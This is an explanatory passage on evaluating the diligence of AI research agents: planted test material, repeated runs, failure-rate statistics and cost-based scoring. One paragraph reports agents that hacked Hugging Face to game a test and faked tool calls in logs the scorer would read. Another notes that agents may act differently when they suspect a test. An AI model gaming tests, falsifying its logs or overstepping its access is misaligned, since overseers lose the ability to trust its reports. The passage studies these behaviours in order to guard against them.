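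A grader, GPT-5 Thinking, reads the Spec, the conversation and a short note on what counts as compliance. It scores the reply five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and the reply passes if the median score is 6 or 7. The pass rate was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. A two-point gap is only about 12 prompts. Guo and Wolfe also warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they don't reflect how important each prompt is or how common such requests are.

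The public set has fewer than three prompts per focus area and doesn't test agentic behaviour, which OpenAI measures internally. A model could therefore score highly without being tested on whether it opens the pages it cites.

To test diligence, a tester would give the agent a real research task and record what it did. The test should use saved copies of web pages, so that every run has the same evidence and the tester knows which pages are current. The tester can then plant problems in that material.

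| What the tester plants | What a careful agent does |
|---|---|
| A popular blog with the old rule, ranked above the city's page | Opens the city's page and reports the new rule |
| A subletting ban deep in the user's lease | Finds the ban and puts it near the top of the answer |
| The same lease without the ban | Doesn't invent one |
| Three blogs that copied one another | Treats them as one source |
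| A city page that won't load | Looks for the ordinance, and says what it couldn't confirm |
| The same question with $20 at stake instead of $12,000 | Stops earlier |

The tester would finalize a checklist for each task before the first run, with some items to check against the agent's log and others against its report. Software could check which pages the agent opened. A model could judge whether the agent followed up on conflicting information, as long as people checked a sample of the model's verdicts. After each run, the tester could also ask the agent what it had read and compare its answer with the log.

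### Why one run isn't enough

An agent that opens the lease today may not open it tomorrow. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on each task in two benchmarks, one for general assistants and one for customer service. They calculated a consistency score for each task from the share of runs that succeeded, p:

consistency = (2p − 1)²

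An agent scores 1 if it succeeds every time or fails every time, so the score has to be read alongside accuracy. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores only 0.36. The models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, became much more accurate over that period but only slightly more reliable. Many also did worse when the researchers reworded a request without changing its meaning.

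Newer models have the same problem on simpler tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The prompts were in groups of four close variants. The five best models got 96–98% right on a single try, but the chance of getting all four variants right four times each, 16 answers in a row, averaged only 86%.

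If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, the chance of 16 right answers in a row would be 61% (0.97^16). The models did better than that because their failures clustered on particular prompts, usually only one of the four variants. The test involved no searching, so it doesn't measure diligence, but it shows why a provider should try several wordings of the tenant's question as well as repeating each one.

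The number of runs a provider needs depends on how rare it needs failures to be. Suppose the agent fails to open the lease in 1% of runs. The chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent runs is then 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. So if the provider sees no failures in 300 runs, it can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 1%.

This is the same calculation as for the auditor's 59 invoices. With no failures in n runs, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, so the provider needs about 3,000 clean runs to support a rate below 0.1%. If it sees one failure in 300 runs, the limit rises to about 1.6%, and it would need about 475 runs in total, with no further failures, to get back to 1%.

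Google estimates a cost of $1 to $3 per query, so 300 runs would cost $300 to $900. That is a small expense for a provider with millions of users, given that even a 1% failure rate would affect 10,000 of every million users who supplied a lease.

The runs have to be independent, though. If the provider tests 60 leases five times each, and the agent always does the same thing with the same lease, the provider has only 60 independent results, and a clean record supports a limit of only about 5%. The checking must also be reliable. If the log check catches only half of the failures, 300 clean results support a limit of about 2%. The limit also applies only to the version of the agent that the provider tested, and to leases like the ones in the test.

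### Scoring too much work as well as too little

Counting the pages an agent opens would be a poor way to score its research, even if agents never opened pages just for show. *SearchAtlas* (2026) found that counts of searches and visited pages were only modestly related to whether an answer was right, and that how an agent organised its evidence was more informative. According to *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (2026), more research activity doesn't reliably improve a report unless the agent also gets specific guidance on what to fix.

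Testing the agent on the lease with and without the ban makes it harder to score well just by opening files. The provider should also keep the test tasks out of training and change where the ban appears in the lease, or the agent may just learn to look at page 14.

An agent might tamper with the log. OpenAI's agents once hacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to game a test. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation of the incident by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. The agents expected the scorer to read their logs, and at least 96 of about 1,300 contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. The provider should therefore record searches and page visits in a system that the agent can't write to.

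Excess effort needs a penalty too, and the stopping rule provides one. For each run, the tester can add the cost of the research to the expected loss that remains. The table compares this total for three agents on the city's rule, using the earlier estimates and 60 cents per page. It assumes that opening more than three pages doesn't reduce the chance of error further.

| Agent | Total cost with $12,000 at stake | Total cost with $20 at stake |
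|---|---|---|
| Always reads only the blog | $2,401 | $4.60 |
| Matches its checking to the stakes | $362 | $2.00 |
| Always opens and reports on 50 pages | $390 | $30.60 |

The lowest total is best. On the $12,000 question, the agent that opens 50 pages does almost as well as the one that adjusts its effort, so a test of only high-stakes questions would hardly penalise it. On the $20 question, the same agent's research costs more than the user could lose. To catch both too little research and too much, a provider has to test low-stakes questions as well as high-stakes ones.

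Agents may behave differently when they suspect a test, so the provider should also check a random sample of real runs. It can see whether the agent opened every page it cited and every file the user supplied, even without knowing the right answer to the user's question. It should remove personal details before anyone reads the logs of these runs, since they may contain a tenant's name, address and lease.
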